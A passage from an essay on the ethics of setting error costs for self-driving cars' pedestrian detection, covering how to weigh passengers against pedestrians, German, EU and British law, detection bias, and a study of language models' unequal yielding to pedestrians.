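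These results all concern whether people would save the larger number of lives, not whether they favour pedestrians or passengers. A woman and a man could agree about saving more lives and still disagree about how many needless stops a pedestrian's safety is worth. Zackova and Romportl tested a more relevant hypothesis, that women would be less willing than men to kill a pedestrian, but they conclude only that larger studies should look into gender.

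The victim's gender seems to matter even less to most people. When Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson tried out their questionnaire, participants considered the age of the people saved and whether they were drivers or pedestrians important, but not their gender, income or social class. There is at least one exception. In a virtual-reality experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues (2014), cited by Habla and colleagues, people tended to sacrifice men.

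### From certain deaths to uncertain detection

In most of these studies, respondents know exactly who will die. When a car has to classify a dark shape, it is uncertain whether anyone is there, and the usual alternative to a possible death is a hard stop rather than another death. How respondents trade one life against another is therefore only a small part of what we need to know to decide how heavily to weigh perception errors.

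The threshold formula shows how small the effect of these preferences would be. Suppose that missing a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, so the car reports a person when the probability that one is there reaches 1%, and that misses hurt only pedestrians while needless stops hurt only the people in the car. If a pedestrian then counts 1.45 times as much as someone in the car, the highest weight that the Swedish road projects suggest, the threshold falls to 0.7%. If people instead judge a needless stop to be only a tenth as bad, it falls to 0.1%. Opinions about how bad a needless stop is can therefore change the threshold far more than opinions about whose life is worth more, but none of these dilemmas measures opinions about needless stops.

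The reluctance to swerve is even harder to apply to perception errors, because it concerns a choice between two directions. When a car may have detected a person, the choice is mostly between braking and driving on. People might be similarly reluctant to have the car brake if that gets someone hurt. They might then consider an injury from a needless stop worse than the same injury from failing to detect a pedestrian, because the car caused it by acting rather than by failing to act. Or they might not blame the car for braking, even if it causes a crash behind it.

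One study supports the second possibility. As Habla and colleagues summarise it, Meder and colleagues (2018) gave people dilemmas in which an action might or might not kill someone. Respondents' judgements varied considerably when they knew the probabilities and less when they didn't. In general, they considered it reasonable for the car to stay in its lane and brake hard, even when another action had a lower expected loss.

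Nazari and Noruzoliaee report that people in three online experiments by Krügel and Uhl (2022) wanted the car to balance several kinds of harm, not just minimise the risk of an accident. A cost matrix can express that balance, but it has more trouble with the preference for braking in lane. If people want the car to brake even when another action has a lower expected cost under the costs they stated, either those costs leave out something they care about or they don't want the car to decide by expected cost.

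## Should harm to passengers and harm to people outside count equally?

Some writers on the ethics of self-driving cars count the same injury equally, whoever suffers it. Some give more weight to people outside the car or to its passengers, and others base the weights on who caused the danger or who already faces the most of it. The choice of weights matters less than it seems to when a car has to decide whether to brake for a possible person, because a pedestrian stands to lose so much more than a belted passenger that equal weights already make the car brake on slight evidence.

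### Equal weight

On the equal-weight view, a broken leg counts the same whether the injured person is a passenger or a pedestrian, and the car should minimize total expected harm. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, calls this the simplest view but argues for a different one. Its main attraction is that nobody has to justify counting one person's injury for less than another's. Self-interest can also support it. If everyone spent the same share of their time inside and outside cars, and a crash would hurt everyone equally badly, the rule that led to the fewest injuries would also be the safest for each person.

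The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that adding up harm in this way ignores who bears a risk and who benefits from it. Taking a risk to save yourself ten minutes is mostly your own business if you are the one in danger, but not if a stranger is, even when the danger is the same.

Equal weights determine only how much an injury counts, so a defender of them can also accept limits on what one person may do to another. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a case where such a limit seems right. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the skid will kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. A rule that only minimised harm would require the car to accelerate. Keeling thinks this demands too much and that the car may brake. But deciding how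 to label a dark shape isn't a decision to hit someone, so such limits seldom conflict with equal weights in perception.

### How equal weights produce very unequal error costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's software estimates a 5% chance that a shape ahead is a person. If someone is there and the car drives on, that person has a 60% chance of a serious injury. Braking hard would stop the car in time, but it has a 0.02% chance of seriously injuring a passenger, whether or not anyone is ahead. A serious injury counts as 1, whether it happens to a passenger or a person outside.

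Driving on would cause an expected 300 serious injuries in 10,000 such situations (0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 per situation). Braking would cause an expected 2 (0.0002 per situation). The car should therefore brake, although 19 of every 20 stops would be needless.

The two options are equally bad when the probability that a person is there is 0.0002 ÷ 0.6, or 1 in 3,000. Missing a person is therefore about 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even though everyone's injuries count equally. The difference arises entirely because being hit by the car is far more dangerous for an unprotected person than a hard stop is for someone wearing a seat belt.

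| Weight on harm | Probability of a person at which the car should brake |
|---|---|
| People outside count double | 1 in 6,000 |
| Equal | 1 in 3,000 |
| Passengers count double | 1 in 1,500 |
| Passengers count 150 times as much | 1 in 20 |

The car should drive on at 5% only if a passenger's injury counts more than 150 times as much as a pedestrian's. No author discussed here proposes a weight close to that high.

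Doubling the weight on people outside has less effect when needless braking also hurts some of them. If half of the braking injuries happen to motorcyclists following the car, the threshold falls only from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,000, because their injuries count double too. With an empty robotaxi, everyone who could be hurt is outside the car, so the threshold stays at 1 in 3,000.

A car that braked at a 1 in 3,000 chance would be almost useless, so developers also have to count discomfort and delay. The threshold for braking rises to 1 in 500 if these make each stop a thousandth as bad as a serious injury, and to about 1 in 60 if they make it a hundredth as bad.

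Some philosophers would not add up small harms like this. Kauppinen assumes that we sometimes shouldn't seriously harm one person to spare others minor harms, however many people would be spared. For example, a driver should set off a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. On this principle, no number of jolted passengers could outweigh a pedestrian's death.

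But if the principle also covered tiny risks of death, the car would have to brake for every shadow. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) repeats a counterexample from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk of killing a worker, and not building it only deprives fans of entertainment. Cities still build stadiums, and the serious argument is over how much to spend on safety. Similarly, it is reasonable to weigh a smoother ride against a very small chance of hitting someone, but not against a large one.

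### More weight for people outside

Pedestrians gain less from the ride than the passengers do and can't opt out of the danger. They also didn't choose the ride, and Kauppinen argues that for this reason a car should, by default, direct more of an unavoidable risk at its user than at an innocent outsider.

In Kauppinen's main example, freak circumstances send Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit Janey or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry has done nothing wrong, but he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine, could have known that such machines sometimes endanger others, and could have stayed at home with little sacrifice. Janey made no such choice, so Kauppinen thinks it fairer for Jerry to bear the harm that results from his. A human driver in the same position might be entitled to save herself, but the car's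 programmer is a third party who owes neither person special protection.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that the user of a car that crashes did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes the blame, but somebody still has to bear the harm, and Jerry's choice helped to create it. Kauppinen considers any risk Janey took by lying near a road negligible compared with the risk of driving.

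The argument doesn't establish how much extra weight developers should use. Kauppinen thinks that Jerry, the passenger, should share the risk with Janey, who is outside the car, because Jerry was careful. He suggests that the car could hold a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. A cost matrix can't reproduce this lottery, because if the two were equally likely to die when endangered, giving Janey even 1% more weight would send the car into the ravine every time.

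The argument also doesn't apply to all passengers. Kauppinen exempts people for whom staying at home would have been an unreasonable burden, such as a driver taking a heart-attack victim to hospital. By the same test, a blind commuter with no other way to get to work shouldn't have to accept extra risk, and neither should a child whose parents ordered the robotaxi. Some people outside the car, unlike Janey, also chose to take a heavy machine onto the road, such as the driver of a lorry behind it. Kauppinen's reasoning therefore supports priority for pedestrians, and probably for cyclists, more than for people outside the car as a group.

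Another reason to favour people outside the car is that, unlike passengers, they haven't consented to the risk. If people have a right not to be endangered by others, it can't be absolute, because every passing car could then violate it and traffic would be impossible. A plausible exception allows exposing people to a risk as part of a fair system that also benefits them.

People who walk on some days and ride on others take part in such a system, because they impose the same kind of risk that they bear. Waymo's injury record suggests that even people who never ride are better off when its cars replace human drivers, which weakens any complaint they have about the cars being there. But that doesn't settle how to divide the remaining risk between them and the passengers.

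Consent therefore supports a minimum standard more clearly than it supports a particular weight. Under that standard, no group outside the car should face more danger than it did from human drivers, even if total injuries fall. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, start from the premise that everyone agrees self-driving cars should save lives. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise crashes could simply shift danger from people in cars to vulnerable road users. A company that published only its total number of crashes would hide such a shift.

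### More weight for passengers

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to promise that the company's future cars would put passengers first. He told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of preventing only one death, it should "save the one in the car". Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, also gives the reasoning that crashes are chaotic, so if a car sacrifices its passengers to spare other people, nobody knows what will happen to those people next.

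Within days, Mercedes said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his remarks. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, Mercedes's parent company. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems have the right to weigh the value of human lives, and that it had never decided in favour of vehicle occupants. It said it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users, and that German law did not allow it to favour one person over another. Jalopnik had no transcript of the interview, so it is unclear how far the quotation misrepresented von Hugo.

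The quoted reasoning is about certainty and doesn't require giving passengers' lives more weight, since a rule that weighted all lives equally would also save the passengers if theirs were the only lives the car could be sure of saving. But that reasoning doesn't justify always putting passengers first, because they often have a better chance of surviving a crash than people outside. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, points out that at low speed, hitting a pedestrian might kill them, while driving into a wall might only injure the passenger.

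Daimler's correction doesn't settle the question either, because a company that refuses to rank lives in a crash must still decide how many hard stops to accept to avoid one missed detection.

Special duties are a better reason for putting passengers first. Keeling mentions that a manufacturer may have an obligation to protect the people in its cars, and a robotaxi company also accepts a fare to carry them safely. Such duties are a good reason to fit seat belts and airbags, which protect passengers without endangering anyone else, but a weaker reason to shift danger onto strangers. For example, a bus company owes its passengers care, but its drivers may not go through an occupied crossing to spare them the jolt of braking.

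Some writers have proposed that makers instead let users choose how far the car protects them. Kauppinen would allow a user to choose self-sacrifice, but not to guarantee their own survival by sacrificing an innocent person. Giving up that guarantee means accepting a very small chance of dying in a rare accident, which is much less to ask than accepting near-certain death. Nyholm and Smids (2016) add in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and less safe.

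*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that companies would follow an ethical restriction that reduced their profits, because they base their decisions on what customers want. This is usually harmless, but with self-driving cars, acting on one customer's preference can injure someone else.

Another argument for favouring passengers is that it could also make people outside safer, by getting more people to use self-driving cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year in some town. Self-driving cars with equal weights injure 80% fewer per trip and take over half of all trips, which leaves 60 injuries. Cars that favour passengers injure only 70% fewer per trip, but if they take over 60% of trips, that leaves 58 injuries. If they take over only 55%, there are about 62 injuries, and pedestrians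 are worse off than with equal weights.

This argument treats a passenger's injury and a pedestrian's as equally bad, and favours passengers only to get more people to use the cars, so it depends on how riders respond. Respondents in the 2016 social-dilemma study were judging cars programmed to sacrifice their passengers, so their answers are little evidence that customers would reject a robotaxi for braking slightly too readily for pedestrians. Customers might well reject one that kept throwing them forward, but developers can weigh that discomfort directly.

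### Weight by responsibility

Kauppinen's account also applies to pedestrians who create the danger themselves. In one case, three students racing home jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards the man, even to save three lives, because the students' recklessness forced the choice.

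In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road that they have good reason to believe is closed. Kauppinen would let the driver steer towards one bystander to save the three. The runners caused the danger as much as the students did, but they couldn't have known about it. People lose part of their protection only if they acted voluntarily and could have foreseen the danger and avoided it without an unreasonable burden.

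Kauppinen gives two reasons for taking responsibility into account. People who could easily have avoided a danger have a weaker complaint if it harms them, and a moral code that ignored responsibility would give people less reason to be careful.

People can break a traffic rule without being responsible in this sense. Someone crossing on a red light may be showing off, but may also be four years old or running from an attacker. The Swedish respondents who gave less weight to adults crossing on red didn't have to tell these cases apart, but a car would. Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future cars can do this, and suggests having human drivers take over where collisions with people are likely, while accepting that the total number of accidents would probably rise. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, many more pedestrians would be hurt under this fairer treatment.

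Such a discount is especially unsuitable for error costs, because they take effect before the car has determined whether anyone is there. If developers assigned a lower cost to missing people away from crosswalks, the software would detect fewer of them, including those who were being careful. The discount would also prevent few needless stops. In the worked example, halving the pedestrian's weight raises the braking threshold only to a 1 in 1,500 chance that someone is there, so the car should still brake when the chance is 5%.

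### Weight to redress existing danger

Counting harm equally already protects cyclists more than drivers in many situations, because the same collision hurts a cyclist more. If streets have long been more dangerous for cyclists or disabled people, redress would go further by giving extra weight to their injuries until the gap narrows. An expert group advising the European Commission has suggested that cars could behave differently around vulnerable groups for this reason.

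One objection to weighting harm by group statistics is that two people with the same injury would count differently. A wheelchair user on a quiet village street might get priority over a pedestrian on a dangerous main road. A supporter could reply that the extra weight is meant to even out risk, not to rank anyone's worth. But giving one group more weight also causes more false alarms, and some of the resulting harm may fall on motorcyclists, who are also vulnerable.

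Hölzer explains that a car may also protect some people less well because of its sensors, training data or algorithms. Children are harder to detect because they are small, and some groups appear too rarely in the data. Suppose a network gives a standing adult in poor light a 20% probability of being a person, but gives a wheelchair user in the same light only 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the software detects the adult and misses the wheelchair user. Anyone who counts the two injuries equally has reason to correct this, without giving either one extra weight.

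Better training data would be the best correction because it would make the probabilities more accurate. Until then, developers could use a lower threshold for wheelchair users, but only if the software has a separate category for wheelchair users. Hölzer notes that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age or gender, so a weight based on such traits would often be applied to the wrong person. A bicycle or wheelchair is easier to recognise, at least in good conditions. Hölzer also recommends measuring performance separately for different groups, because an overall average can hide the fact that the car often misses people in one group.

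### Choosing a rule and choosing a victim

Setting an error cost differs from deciding whom to hit in a particular crash. Raising the cost of every failure to detect a person makes such failures less likely for everyone on foot, and developers don't know who will later step into the road. A rule that sends the car into a pedestrian to save five passengers singles out someone who was otherwise safe.

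Nyholm and Smids stress that planners have time and can consult the people affected and consider any relevant fact. They say this may make it easier to justify minimising expected deaths when planning in advance than when judging what a driver did in an emergency.

People seem reluctant to choose victims when they have an alternative. Hölzer discusses a study by Bigman and Gray in which respondents could choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. When the choice was between saving more or fewer lives, the study's supplementary data show that 81.6% preferred equal treatment and 17.9% preferred to save more lives. Hölzer found that a 2025 book by Paulo and Kirchmair had apparently swapped these two figures. The results suggest that many people don't want the car to choose between groups at all,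 whereas giving everyone's harm equal weight would mean saving the larger group.

But a general rule can be unfair even if it singles out no individual. Over millions of miles, a company can estimate how many people a threshold will fail to protect, even if it can't name them. A cost matrix that assigns a low cost to failing to detect cyclists puts every cyclist at greater risk.

One way to avoid choosing victims is to have the car brake in its lane. Davnall argues that this is always the least risky response when a single car can't avoid a collision. When an object is within the car's stopping distance, the car has room only for a sharp swerve, which could make it lose its grip on the road, and it seldom knows enough about the alternatives to justify that danger. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds that the car shouldn't swerve unless it can do so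 without imposing risks on others. Hölzer also wants braking to be the default.

Davnall's solution would remove many of the choices between victims, but it doesn't specify how sure the car must be before it brakes. It also covers only single-vehicle crashes, so it doesn't settle whether to brake for a shape that may be a person when a motorcyclist is close behind.

### Do the criticisms of trolley cases apply to error costs?

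Much of this debate uses trolley cases, named after a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The person choosing knows exactly what each option will do. Critics doubt that such cases help with self-driving cars, and some of their objections might also count against moral arguments about how heavily to weigh different perception errors.

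Himmelreich first worries that such crashes may hardly ever happen. The collision must be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to determine who is harmed. At low speed it may have time to do so, but the passengers would probably survive. At a speed high enough to kill them, it may have too little control. Himmelreich recommends studying ordinary situations instead, such as crosswalks and left turns. Keeling replies that imaginary cases can still show which considerations matter, just as the ideal gas law helps to explain real gases although no gas is ideal. Error costs don't need this defence because they already apply in ordinary driving.

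Nyholm and Smids object that trolley cases leave out risk. In their example, a truck is about to hit a self-driving car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by swerving towards an elderly pedestrian. Many people would reject swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but might accept it if the chance of killing them were 1%. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

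The example doesn't establish this. Suppose the five passengers will certainly die if the car stays on course, and someone gives the pedestrian's death 100 times the weight of a passenger's. If swerving has a 100% chance of killing the pedestrian, its expected harm is 100, compared with 5 for staying on course, so the car should stay on course. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm of swerving is only 1, so the car should swerve. Any weight between 5 and 500 gives the same two answers.

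Keeling replies more generally that trolley cases help to decide how bad an outcome is, while a separate step accounts for how likely it is. The cost-based decision rule separates the two in the same way. Davnall rejects this separation, partly because of the stadium example. The separation fails for error costs. A needless stop may do nothing or may cause a fatal collision, so anyone who gives it a single cost has already judged how likely each outcome is and how much risk is acceptable.

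Paulo and Kirchmair go further than Keeling and deny that the probability of an object being human is part of the moral issue. Hölzer objects that workable laws have to deal with such probabilities and with injuries of different severity. Hölzer is clearly right about error costs, since the central question there is how likely an object must be to be a person before the car should brake.

Himmelreich also argues that trolley cases suit cars that follow explicit rules, whereas engineers mostly train neural networks. Keeling concedes that programming a fixed list of answers to crashes therefore won't work, but thinks moral principles can still guide the engineers. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a cost matrix, at least in cars that still sort what they detect into categories.

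Himmelreich's political objection applies fully to error costs. People disagree about moral principles, so a society needs a compromise that most of its members can accept, and a philosopher's preferred weights cannot provide that alone. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but says it is not enough, because the public could agree on something immoral. If most people voted to count a cyclist's injury half as much as anyone else's, cyclists would still have good reason to object.

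## What do official ethics rules and the law allow?

Several of the ethics codes and laws discussed here limit the weights behind error costs, though none mentions the costs themselves. German and EU law forbid cars to weigh lives by gender when they can't avoid endangering someone. EU law also forbids cars to put their passengers' lives above those of people outside. These rules don't regulate whose opinions developers use to set error costs, and they don't prevent a car from detecting some groups less reliably than others.

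### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write guidelines for self-driving cars. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Only one member was a woman. The commission's 20 rules are not binding, but Germany later put some of them into law.

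Under rule 5, cars should prevent accidents wherever this is practically possible and drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". This favours a high cost for missing a pedestrian or cyclist, but braking for a false alarm can endanger a motorcyclist behind the car, who is vulnerable too. The rule also supports reducing risk by driving more slowly, rather than only by adjusting error costs. A slower car has more time to identify a dark shape, so it needs fewer hard stops on weak evidence.

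Rule 7 gives human life top priority when a car can't avoid a dangerous situation. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew this could go wrong, for example if the damaged property were a road tanker full of oil, but it preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement.

Rule 7 makes it more dangerous to mistake a person for something else. If a car is allowed to hit a dog to avoid a person, it could hit a child whom its software labels as a dog. The more faithfully a car follows the rule, the higher the cost of such confusions should be.

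Rule 7 doesn't require the car to brake for every shadow, because a needless stop can also injure people, and the rule doesn't rank one person's injury against another's. It also doesn't mention comfort or delay. If developers read it to mean that comfort may never be weighed against any risk of injury, they would have to use the 1 in 3,000 threshold from the previous section's worked example, which would make the car almost useless.

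Rule 9 is the most directly relevant to error costs. In an unavoidable accident, it prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims, which means sacrificing one person to save others. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule.

The commission explains this difference by comparing programming a car to minimise victims with compulsory vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers everyone's risk. The programming could be justified in the same way, as long as it reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure". The commission doesn't accept this as a reason to sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several others.

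A cost matrix is general programming in this sense, because developers set it long before anyone steps into the road. The condition about equal measure is harder to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can choose between two settings for all the cars in a town:

| | Pedestrians injured per year | Motorcyclists injured per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 20 |
| Setting A | 20 | 4 |
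| Setting B | 10 | 6 |

Setting A cuts injuries by 80% among both pedestrians and motorcyclists. Setting B brakes more readily for possible pedestrians, so it cuts pedestrians' injuries by 90% but motorcyclists' by only 70%. With Setting B, 16 people are injured instead of the 24 with Setting A, and both groups are much safer than they were with human drivers. Read literally, the commission's condition still allows only Setting A. That seems too strict, because almost any change to an error cost helps one group more than another. The previous section's minimum standard, that no group should be worse off than with human drivers, would be more workable, but the commission doesn't state its condition that way.

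The last sentence of Rule 9 forbids people who help create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who are not involved. But the commission also refuses to require a car's user to die for others, and says that protecting oneself doesn't automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It doesn't define who is "involved". Someone standing on the pavement clearly isn't, and a motorcyclist behind the car probably is, but a pedestrian crossing the road could be counted either way.

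The sentence seems to rule out anything like the egoistic matrix of 2019, which made the software overlook people on the pavement to protect the passenger from walls. It is less helpful for ordinary error costs, because a developer who lets the software miss a few people to avoid many needless stops isn't obviously sacrificing anyone.

### The European expert group

Three years later, 14 independent experts advised the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Their chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had also co-written the 2016 social-dilemma study. Recommendation 5 would let cars reduce risk more for groups that are now in more danger, rather than equally for everyone.

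They propose to compare each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 3% of the hours and 9% of the deaths, for example, their ratio would be 3. Regulators could then require carmakers to show how their cars lower this ratio, perhaps by slowing near cyclists or leaving them more room. Total harm to any other group must not rise above its current level. Setting B would meet that condition, because motorcyclists are still safer than they were with human drivers.

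Under the recommendation, developers could raise the cost of missing a cyclist until the ratio falls, as long as the extra braking doesn't leave another group worse off than it is now. Bonnefon and his fellow experts insist that this would only correct an inequality, not value cyclists' safety more highly. That distinction doesn't affect the cost matrix, and the car behaves the same way whatever reason its developers had for the higher number.

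The recommendation also applies only where a car can detect the group accurately and reliably. This limit makes sense for a rule about slowing down near cyclists, since a car can't slow down for someone it hasn't detected. But it could excuse carmakers from doing anything for the people their cars detect worst.

Recommendation 8, on user choice, concerns consent to the use of personal data and competition between mobility services. It does not support letting passengers choose error costs that protect them by putting other people at greater risk.

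### Gender in binding law

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. The Act requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. These requirements still applied in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service.

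The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. A car therefore may not treat a woman's death as more or less serious than a man's when it has to endanger one of them.

It is less clear whether the ban covers ordinary perception, where the car can usually brake for everyone. A matrix with separate costs for failing to detect women and failing to detect men might fall outside the ban's wording. It would still be hard to defend, because the government derived the ban from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life, which also apply outside emergencies. The question matters little in practice for now, because the matrices discussed so far put all humans in a single category.

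The ban doesn't prevent developers from using error costs that women chose. A matrix based on women's answers to the survey by Chan and colleagues would give women's judgement more weight, but it would apply the same costs to every pedestrian, male or female. The ban would also allow a matrix based only on men's answers, so it doesn't protect against an unrepresentative panel.

Wheelchair users are a harder case because the government's examples include physical constitution. Bonnefon and the other European experts suggest that cars might be more careful around wheelchair users and young children, but the German ban rules out weighting by physical constitution or age. A car can satisfy both by slowing down early, before anyone's life is unavoidably at risk. The lower detection threshold for wheelchair users described in the previous section would also apply at this early stage.

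### Passengers and pedestrians in binding law

Being a passenger or a pedestrian is probably not a personal characteristic under the German Act. The government's list of examples isn't complete, but everything on it is a trait that stays with a person wherever they go, whereas someone can switch between passenger and pedestrian several times a day. So the Act seems to leave open whether a car may give different weights to people inside and outside it.

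Another provision may reflect equal concern for people inside and outside the car. When a driverless car reaches its limits, it has to stop in a safe place. The bill defined this safe stop in terms of the safety of other road users and third parties. The Act as passed also lists the car's occupants, and it does not rank the groups.

The EU's rules are more explicit. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, contains the same ban on weighting by personal characteristics in its technical annex. The annex also provides that protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting people inside, and that the vehicle's strategy for avoiding or reducing collisions should take road users' vulnerability into account. Counting passengers' lives double would conflict with the annex, but equal weights would not, and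 extra weight for pedestrians probably wouldn't either.

In practice, these rules still affected few cars in 2026. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, EU approval for driverless cars was limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, and carmakers had not yet introduced them in significant numbers in Germany.

Developers could also favour passengers while formally complying with the EU rule, by making a large allowance for discomfort and delay. In the previous section's example, such an allowance raised the threshold for braking from 1 in 3,000 to as much as 1 in 60, the same effect as counting passengers' injuries about 50 times as much as pedestrians'. Some allowance for comfort is necessary, but a regulator who checked only the weights on injury would miss its size, which matters most.

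British law sets a general standard of safety instead. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer overall. Neither aim determines how to divide the remaining risk. A car that injured fewer people in total but more cyclists could fit the aim of safer roads, though a careful and competent driver presumably wouldn't endanger cyclists to reduce total injuries. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

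UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation sets a standard for the car's performance but gives no method for weighing one road user's harm against another's. The trade-off between failing to detect pedestrians and stopping needlessly also rarely arises on these roads.

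### Unequal detection without unequal weights

A ban on weighting prevents only weights that somebody has chosen, so a network can still give some groups lower probabilities. Brandao (2019) labelled the people in a standard collection of photographs by age and gender and tested 24 leading pedestrian detectors on them. All 24 missed children more often than adults. Their average miss rates for women and men also differed, but not by a statistically significant amount.

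These detectors are old, so we can infer little about current robotaxis from the size of the gap. But none of the laws above clearly prohibits such a gap. The German ban applies to what the accident-avoidance system is designed to do, and nobody designed it to miss children. The vehicle's keeper has to compensate anyone it injures, even if the keeper was not at fault, but compensation doesn't improve the car's ability to detect children.

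### Models that stop for some pedestrians more than others

A self-driving car can also treat pedestrians unequally after detecting them. Some researchers want large language models, or vision-language models that also take in images, to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would stop equally readily for all pedestrians. They had reason for concern, because an American study had found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for human drivers to let them cross.

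The test of language models used 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. It added a personal trait, such as the pedestrian's gender or a disability, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Each model then had to decide whether the car should stop.

Vision-language models needed a different test, because no one has photographs of identical scenes with different pedestrians. Here Yoldas and colleagues used images in which the model itself had indicated that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. They asked the model separately whether the car should stop and what traits the pedestrian probably had. The table gives some of the results:

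| Model | Input | Comparison | Share of scenes in which the car would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | Woman / gender not mentioned | 61% / 92% |
| Mistral | Text | Woman / man | 98% / 97% |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Paralysed / other disability labels | 95% / at least 99.6% |
| Qwen-3-VL | Images | Judged female / judged male | 35% / 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | Judged fair-skinned / judged dark-skinned | 7% / 0% |

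The text results are the stronger evidence because only the pedestrian's described trait changed. Qwen-3 switched from stopping to not stopping in nearly a third of the scenes when the pedestrian was described as a woman instead of with no gender given. GPT-4o, the largest model tested, almost always stopped, and most of its differences between descriptions were not statistically significant.

The direction of gender bias varied by model. Qwen-3 stopped less often for women than for men, while Mistral and Qwen-3-VL stopped slightly more often for women. Disability had the most consistent effect, and every language model stopped least readily for pedestrians described as paralysed. This may be partly because a model could infer that a paralysed person isn't about to walk into the road. That inference can't explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for pedestrians described as nonspeaking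 or as having ADHD.

The image results are harder to interpret. The models mostly did not stop, even when they had just indicated that stopping was necessary, so they drove poorly around both women and men. The scenes also differed, so a model could stop more often for women for reasons unrelated to gender, for example if the women in these photographs were closer to the car than the men. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is less robust.

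Neither test involved a moving car. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because a car might have to run its model on board. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to treat pedestrians differently without anyone specifying a weight, but not that any robotaxi does so.

The German ban would probably not apply to such a model at an ordinary crossing, because the car could stop and so avoid putting anyone's life at risk. The European experts' recommendation to audit driving algorithms for unwanted effects is more useful. A regulator could require companies to report how often their cars detect and stop for people in different groups, whether or not the software assigns a weight to any of them.

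Auditing can conflict with the simplest remedy, which is to hide personal traits from the model. Hiding them might help, since most models stopped more often when they were given no information about the pedestrian's traits. But Yoldas and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of their image test because it refused to guess the traits of people in images, presumably as a safeguard against discrimination. The European experts also suggest that a car might slow down for a wheelchair user, which it can't do if it can't recognise the wheelchair.

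## Whose answers should count, and how should they be collected and combined?

Engineers can measure how often a car fails to detect people and how often it brakes needlessly, but deciding how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one missed detection is a value judgement. The law mostly leaves open who should make it. The public has a strong claim to a say because it bears the risks. But a survey's result depends on who takes part, which standpoint researchers ask them to adopt, and how the researchers average the answers.

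### Why engineers can't settle the costs by themselves

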